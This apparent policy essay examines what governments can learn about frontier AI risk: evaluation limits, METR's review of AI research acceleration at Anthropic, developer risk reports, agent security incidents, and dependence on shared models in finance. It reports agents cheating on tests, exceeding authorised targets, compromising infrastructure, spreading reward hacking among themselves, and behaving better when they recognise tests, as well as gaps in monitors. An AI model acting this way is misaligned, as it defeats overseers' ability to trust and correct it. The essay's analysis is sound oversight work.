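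Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included some work of this kind. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

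Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such tests with developers' internal measures. The comparison uses time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good argument against using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is a weaker argument against tests of hacking, because a hacker, like a model in a test, finds out at once whether an exploit works. The comparison is also limited because METR did not measure the longer horizons directly.

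### Tracking how often models cheat

Some tests measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it cheats, rather than what it can do. If testers repeated the same scenarios with each new model, the cheating rate could become an early-warning indicator, but changes in a low rate would be hard to detect. If a model cheats in 4 of 500 runs, or 0.8 percent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 percent, so a doubling of the measured rate in the next version might be chance. A low rate can also add up to many incidents. At 0.8 percent, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day would cheat about 80 times a day.

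The result also depends on detecting the cheating. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid, and uses another AI model to look for such cases. Because that monitor may miss some, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Developers often build behavioural tests after a failure. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but the test came too late to warn of the incident that prompted it, and a developer that knows about a failure can train specifically against it.

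Models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A cheating rate of zero in a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will not cheat when working unsupervised in a company.

### When the score becomes a target

Bank risk weights became much less informative about risk once banks managed their business to suit the weights. Conduits, for example, lowered banks' capital requirements but left the banks with nearly all the risk.

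An AI developer could do something similar if a high score meant a delayed release. It could give the model weaker tools or fewer attempts, or train it to refuse the tasks in the test. A thief who copied the model could supply better tools and train the refusals away. Developers have less reason to hide skills they want to sell, such as programming, so tests for hacking or weapons are more likely than general tests to understate what a model can do.

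Even so, governments would be worse off without these tests. The time horizon rose roughly twentyfold from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, which an error of 2.3 times in either direction could not explain by itself. Governments could not have learned from computing power alone that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network. They have good reason to demand precautions when a model scores high and testers have ruled out cheating, but little reason to drop those precautions because of a low score.

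Officials who want warning before a model is released depend on its developer. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, cannot test every important one, and publishes a time horizon only after the model is released.

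## What can be seen only inside AI companies?

Early access to a model is only one of the things that a developer controls. Outsiders normally cannot observe:

- which unreleased models exist, what they can do and what staff use them for;
- how much of the company's research AI systems carry out;
- how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe;
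- security breaches and near misses, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions but does no damage;
- test results that lead the company to restrict a model, or to stop or delay its release.

Even a sharp change inside a company may not be visible from outside. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published a month later, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, and the published percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, too little to notice from electricity use.

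The acceleration of AI research is probably the most important item on the list, because a government that plans for the old pace of progress will have less time than it thinks. METR examined this at length from inside one developer in autumn 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team data on each stage of training, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's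 models.

The main measure that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), gives the rates as 15 points a year before and 29 after. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the last year's progress would have taken about 23 months.

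METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted an important qualification: METR is uncertain how scores on such tasks relate to wider real-world ability.

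Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests that either the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its rivals do. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy. All the estimates are above 1, which is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but they could not show whether a company had crossed a threshold of exactly 2.

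Including the unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. The public models alone also fit a more reassuring interpretation, that the Mythos models were a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The internal models rule that out, although dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Outside experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

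Readers cannot check most of the case for METR's conclusion. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The public therefore knows that capabilities are improving faster, but not whether safety work's share of computing power is growing or shrinking.

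METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

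If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve because of better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Software improvements in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

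pace of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power follows its old trend, labour must become 4 times as productive to double the pace and 9 times to triple it. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests the figure may now be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12. The two estimates are close, but both are rough.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar model, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power one of 0.45. If both double, the pace of software progress also doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). After allowing for the contribution of added computing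 power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

The disagreement matters for policy because acceleration that comes from AI can compound, while acceleration that depends on experiments slows when a company runs out of chips. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that limit computing power for research. But outsiders do not know how much computing power Anthropic devotes to research. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because a company can change how much computing power it uses for experiments without changing the size of its final training runs.

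### What the risk reports left out

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report the following March and thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

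METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 report's treatment of automated research, finding in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Its argument also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This is a serious omission for early warning, because overseers who wait for full automation will miss the buildup of risk.

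The next report appeared in August. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

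METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, crossing the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

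In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A threshold that counts expected progress is sensible because it can give warning before the acceleration is complete, just as banks need notice before a higher capital buffer takes effect. But the company makes the forecast, holds the evidence for it and decides when to announce the result. If Anthropic's models did cross the threshold by 15 July, the announcement came 118 days late. At the pace METR estimated, the company made as much progress in those 118 days as it used to make in seven and a half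 months.

The reports are still valuable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came to welcome them after initial scepticism because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. The August report, for example, disclosed a gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. An inspector who only asked staff about such problems during those months would not have learned of this one.

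### Which numbers could companies report?

OpenAI has published more regular figures on its own acceleration. In its November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

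The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that researchers chose which tasks to delegate. That choice affects the completion rate. Suppose researchers delegate 60 easy tasks, of which agents complete 70 percent, and 40 hard ones, of which they complete 10 percent. The overall rate is 46 percent. If the researchers instead delegate 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, the rate drops to 34 percent, although the agents are as good as before. If they delegate only easy tasks, it rises to 70 percent. A company could avoid this problem by also giving each new model the same private set of tasks every quarter, until the set becomes too easy.

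The amount of code an AI company writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of its progress. In August, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Kwa, a METR researcher whose analysis some colleagues dispute, examines how work other than coding can limit progress. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to test, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects. The researcher may also use the faster coding to try less promising ideas, so a company could produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

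Surveys of staff cover the work that tests leave out, but people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to tests and to controlled trials, which are expensive. When Anthropic published a survey on how much its Mythos model helped employees, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic facts, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic for its own precisely defined estimate, even if some of the evidence had to stay secret.

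| Measure | Published figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of a capability index, with unreleased models included | 29 points a year at Anthropic, up from 15 | The tests become too easy, or developers train for them |
| Share of delegated tasks that agents complete unaided | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | Researchers change what they delegate |
| Agents' working time | 3.1 workdays for each human workday at OpenAI in August | Slow and wasted work counts in full |
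| Spending on agents | $2,400 a day for the median researcher at OpenAI | Prices change, and heavy use may achieve little |
| Experiments per researcher | A record at OpenAI in August | More computing power has the same effect |
| Share of code that AI writes | A "large majority" at Anthropic | Code may not be the bottleneck |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times at Anthropic | Staff may interpret the question differently |
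| Computing power for safety work | None | The company decides what counts as safety |

The working-time figure is the easiest to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces proportionally more science. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

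The most useful regular report would probably show both how much the index has grown and how computing power is divided. The index is closest to what a government wants to know, and the computing figures would help the government tell whether AI or more chips caused a change in it. OpenAI already measures many of these things, and it argues that governments should require developers to publicly track their progress towards automated research.

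### The Hugging Face incident

Measures of average progress give no warning of a single serious failure. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. METR later published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Outsiders can investigate this only with detailed records of what the agents did and wrote, which the developer normally holds.

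Unlike an attack on another company, a breach inside an AI developer may have no outside witness. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. The public could not see how far training had fallen until OpenAI published a chart on 6 September, 48 days later. In November, dprkay drew attention on an internet forum to a separate brief report from OpenAI, which dates the breach to 19 July and places it during tests of hacking ability.

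OpenAI gave a fairly frank account, including the setback to its own research, but it chose when to release the account and what to include. Other developers could have used the information within days to check their own systems, and a government would have needed it just as soon to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Legal duties to report incidents could require companies to share information that quickly.

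Finding a breach also depends on the company's monitoring. Bot Mutiny summarises a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July, so a lack of alerts in early July was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The timing does not establish that these vulnerabilities played any part in the breach. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

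### Reviewers who depend on an invitation

Such knowledge leaves a company most systematically through outside reviewers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the danger from agents they used internally. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This is a much better result than that of the November assessment, and it suggests that reviewers can publish more about how agents behave than about how a company improves its models.

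In October Anthropic went further and gave METR's team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators needed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

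Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other developers. This argument is reasonable for training methods, since publishing them might speed up the process that METR was measuring. It is much weaker for an overall figure such as the share of computing power spent on safety, which would do little to help a rival build a better model.

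Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment, and urged Congress to subpoena the company for the rest. Confidential disclosure to a government would largely address the concern about rivals, though secrets could then leak from the government too. A more basic weakness of voluntary review is that the company can narrow its scope. Anthropic could drop METR's check on computing power halfway through, whereas a bank cannot drop part of a government examination.

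### What staff can say

Employees sometimes disclose information that formal reports omit. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

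Anthropic's last point is also an argument against rules that apply only at release. The Axios report, like the open letter of 2024, is a reason for a government to ask questions, but it gives the government little to act on. It contains no test results that could be compared with those of public models, and outsiders can't tell how many employees hold these views or how much those employees know about the models.

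Staff also take a risk when they talk to outsiders. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

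The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that gives evaluators confidential data needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, which could weaken evaluations that rely on staff interviews, as METR's assessment of Anthropic partly did. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what employees may tell the evaluator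 and who decides disputes.

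## Can anyone tell how much depends on the same few AI models?

An AI developer can count the requests a customer sends to its model, but it may not know whether they come from a recipe app or a hospital's admissions desk. The hospital may not know which model its software supplier uses. Dependence on a few models can therefore grow for years before anyone knows its full extent.

### Ten careful firms

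Suppose ten firms each rely on an AI model for an essential service, and each service has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the firms use ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten services fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. If they all use the same model, and every failure comes from that model, the chance is 1 percent.

| Arrangement | All ten fail in a year | At least one fails in a year | No failures in ten years |
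|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 1 in 10^20 | 9.6% | 37% |
| Two unrelated models, with five firms on each | 0.01% | 2.0% | 82% |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 90% |

Each firm faces the same risk in every row, so none would notice the difference from its own position. Even a firm that has tested the model thoroughly and trained its staff well cannot prevent an outage, a faulty update or an attack at the developer. Past experience is also misleading. Sharing one model is the arrangement most likely to get through a decade without a failure, so a supervisor who judged by past failures would prefer it even though it is the most dangerous.

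Shared suppliers have already caused failures of this kind. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services across countries in July 2024. It also describes a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October that affected card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions. Neither failure began with an AI model, but many AI models run on the same cloud services.

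### Why financial authorities worry

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of AI with the known sources of systemic risk in finance. When only a few companies supply a service, they become hubs connected to everyone. High costs keep new suppliers out and make it hard for customers to leave when a supplier suffers a software fault or ransomware attack. Institutions that use the same models are also likely to react to a shock in the same way, like the ten banks that all planned to sell the same bond.

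People tend to lose trust in an algorithm and abandon it quickly once they see it make mistakes, so news of a flaw could lead many institutions to drop the same model at once, with few alternatives available. Supervisors may not learn that a supplier has no substitute until it fails. Most suppliers are also likely to be outside the scope of financial regulation, and often in another country.

Cecchetti and colleagues want regulators to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for the speed and scale of AI, and to consider making AI suppliers bear some of the losses they cause. More capital would help a bank survive an outage but would not restore the service, so a bank with no backup still could not process payments while the system that checks them for fraud was down.

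Andrew Bailey of the FSB also warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in an August 2026 letter that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets, according to the FSB's summary (2026). He gave "highly concentrated third-party service providers" as his reason for particular concern and advised preparing for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Bailey also said many countries had no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters.

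### What the FSB would measure

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes tracking dependence on the same few AI models through indicators for three properties of an AI service.

| Property | Possible indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality (whether a failure would stop essential work) | Registers of critical AI services, suppliers named in banks' recovery plans | Firms mostly judge this themselves |
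| Concentration (how many firms rely on one supplier) | Number of critical services behind one supplier, market shares | Suppliers' own suppliers are hard to trace |
| Substitutability (how easily users could switch) | Cost and performance of rival models, time needed to switch | Little sign that authorities study it in depth |

None of these properties necessarily creates systemic risk by itself. If every bank used the same model to summarise meetings, the service would be highly concentrated, but its failure would do little harm. The danger arises when a critical service has few suppliers and no quick replacement. The FSB would also count how many systemically important institutions rely on outside AI for critical work, and what share of the sector's assets they hold.

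In early 2025 the FSB asked its members what they already monitored and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on AI use, usually by surveying financial firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow about tenfold between two annual surveys.

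The answers are also hard to compare, because some banks report a model they have bought and adapted as a supplier's, while others report it as their own. The FSB concluded that monitoring was "still at an early stage", which seems fair, although most authorities said they planned to do more.

Some of the best public data came from Britain. In 2024 the three most commonly named model suppliers received 44 percent of financial firms' mentions of suppliers, up from 18 percent in 2022. Outside companies had implemented 33 percent of the firms' AI uses, up from 17 percent. Firms considered only about 16 percent of their AI uses highly important to their business, which suggests that a failure would have done limited damage at the time. But counting mentions is a poor measure of how much depends on each supplier, because a bank that uses a model for one internal chatbot counts as much as a bank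 that uses it to approve every loan.

The FSB found no direct measure of how different firms' AI models interact, and no stress-test results. Outages are a partial substitute because they show who was relying on a service. The FSB cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors apparently relied on the same chatbot, but no authority had a list of them.

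### Many agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the ten-firm example a more general form. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They imagine a large number of AI agents built on one model. Each agent does some harm through its own errors, and occasionally a fault in the model causes harm through all of them. As the number of agents grows, their separate errors average out, but the shared fault does not. The average harm per agent in the worst years approaches:

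harm in the worst years = (M × p ÷ w) + μ

M is the harm per agent from the shared fault, p is the chance of that fault in a year, w is the share of years that count as the worst, and μ is the average harm from an agent's own errors. The formula applies when p is no larger than w.

Suppose each agent in a group loses $1,000 a year to its own errors, and a fault in the model they share has a 1 percent chance each year of costing every agent another $100,000. Years with the shared fault make up a fifth of the worst 5 percent of years, so the average loss in those worst years is $21,000 per agent, however many agents there are. If the same fault struck each agent independently, a very large group would lose about $2,000 per agent every year. The long-run average is $2,000 per agent in both cases, so an overseer could not tell from average losses which group shared a model.

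Interaction between agents can add to the harm. Suppose each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others, for example because it acts on their output. This multiplies the total harm by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is 0.5. With no common shock, a constant λ makes the harm larger without making it much more volatile.

But agents may defer to one another more under stress. If λ rises from 0.2 in normal times to 0.8 in a crisis, the $1,000 of harm from each agent's own errors becomes $5,000 instead of $1,250. The losses of all the agents then rise together, even if no two use the same model. Buying models from different developers would not remove this risk, but separating the agents into groups that do not interact would reduce it, provided the groups do not all come under stress at once.

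Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers in their model for illustration. To use it for real forecasts, a government would need to know how often agents cause harm, how severe the harm is, how many systems each agent can reach, how easily harm spreads between them, and how likely a catastrophe is. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities from real deployments and markets the central open problem.

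They also conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that governments would have to limit dependence on any single model in advance. For irreversible harm, this follows almost directly from their assumption that monitoring detects an action only after it has happened. Dependence itself would still need monitoring, because in their model the irreversible harm from a shared fault is proportional to the share of agents exposed to it, and a government has to measure that share before it can limit it.

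### Cheating that spreads

In a related calculation, Nagaraj and Lee estimate how far a compromise could spread between agents. They multiply the average number of connections per agent by the chance that the compromise passes along each connection. If the result is below 1, the outbreak dies out. With ten connections and an 8 percent chance, the result is 0.8. At 15 percent, it is 1.5, and a large outbreak would reach about 58 percent of the agents. An overseer who watched only for large outbreaks would get little warning as the figure approached 1.

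*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured something similar in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents working alone tailored their code anyway.

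Vaid then let agents see a file of their teammates' work. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the file still cheated, even though nearly all of the cheats were marked as rejected.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three rounds after the first agents copied the cheat, 30 percent of agents were cheating where the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent where they posted warnings.

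This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a risk that comes from their interaction. However, the size of the effect depended on the model and the instructions. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, cheating rose from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68 when the instructions included one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Testing a single agent with that sentence could have revealed the weakness.

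The effect also faded over time. Earlier exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference once a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work, which would be easy to add to existing tests.

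### Suppliers behind suppliers

Suppose five hospitals each buy scheduling software from a different company, so their accounts make them look well diversified as a group. But three of the companies use the same AI model, and a fourth uses a rival model that runs in the same data centre. A fault in the shared model would affect three hospitals, and a power failure at the data centre would affect four.

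Financial firms have the same difficulty. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications, and considers it one of the hardest areas to assess. For example, a bank may depend on a chip maker only through its cloud supplier. Authorities usually survey banks but not AI companies. A software supplier may also treat its choice of model as a trade secret, or change models without telling its customers. A firm that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with the developer, so its dependence on that model would not appear in a list of contracts.

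The European Union comes closest to a solution. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), its financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisors used these registers as the starting point for a list of critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts 19 companies on the list, including cloud, data-centre and network providers and sellers of specialised financial technology. All are now subject to direct oversight.

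Cecchetti and colleagues describe the law as covering critical suppliers only for their cloud services, which seems too narrow a description given that list. Their more important criticism is that the law aims to make suppliers resilient but does not address the systemic risk they create. A register of contracts can also show that a bank pays a cloud company without showing which AI model runs the bank's fraud checks, and it does not cover hospitals or power grids.

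### What would a register of dependencies cost?

A register designed for AI would start from essential services. For each one, the operator would name the model, the company that supplies it and the cloud where it runs. The operator would also say how long the service could continue without the model and how long it would take to switch to another. Software suppliers would have to give their customers the information needed to complete the entry.

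The register's cost would depend mainly on how many operators had to take part. Suppose 5,000 operators each spend ten working days a year on their entries, at $600 a day, and the government employs 30 people to check and analyse the results, at $200,000 each. The total is $36 million a year. If the register helped operators reduce the damage from a $20 billion outage by 5 percent, it would save $1 billion, enough to justify the cost if the chance of such an outage were above 3.6 percent a year. All these figures are invented, and the 5 percent is the most doubtful, because a register prevents no damage unless somebody uses it to arrange backups.

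A government could get a rough map sooner by asking the developers for their billing records. A few companies sell most of the language models that businesses use, and their records identify their direct customers. American regulators collect data on tri-party repo in a similar way, from the one bank that settles the trades. Billing records would miss customers who buy through a software supplier and would not show which uses are critical, but officials could use the records to decide which operators to question first.

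With quarterly updates, the register could give early warning. If the share of hospitals that relied on one model for admissions rose from 10 to 30 percent in a year, officials would know before the model failed. They could also work out in advance which hospitals would lose service and which had no backup. Nagaraj and Lee argue that widespread use of one model makes it a more attractive target. A list of everything that depends on the model would also make an attack easier to plan, so the government would have to keep the detailed entries secret.

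The register would not show whether two models would make the same mistake because their developers used similar training data, a danger that Hacker and colleagues describe. It would also rely on operators' guesses about how quickly they could switch models. British authorities discovered in 2022 how much speed can matter, when some pension funds had enough assets but could not raise cash in time. A hospital that expects to switch models within a day may never have tried. Officials could ask it to disconnect the model for an hour at a quiet time and record which services stopped.

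## What must AI developers tell governments, and what falls outside the rules?

By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI developers to report some of the information that only they have. These laws mainly concern the dangers of individual models, so a government would not learn from the reports how many hospitals rely on the same model. Many of the duties also begin only when a company releases a model or somebody is hurt, which is late for a government trying to detect a buildup of risk.

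### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before it is trained. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

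The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice drawn up by independent experts in 2025 adds deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

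Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, these powers let the Commission check what companies report. But they are only four months old, so there is hardly any record of how the Commission uses them, and the public sees little of what the AI Office receives.

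### California

California's law is narrower, but the public sees more of the results. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, like the one in the earlier example, would be presumed risky in Europe but fall outside the Californian law. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

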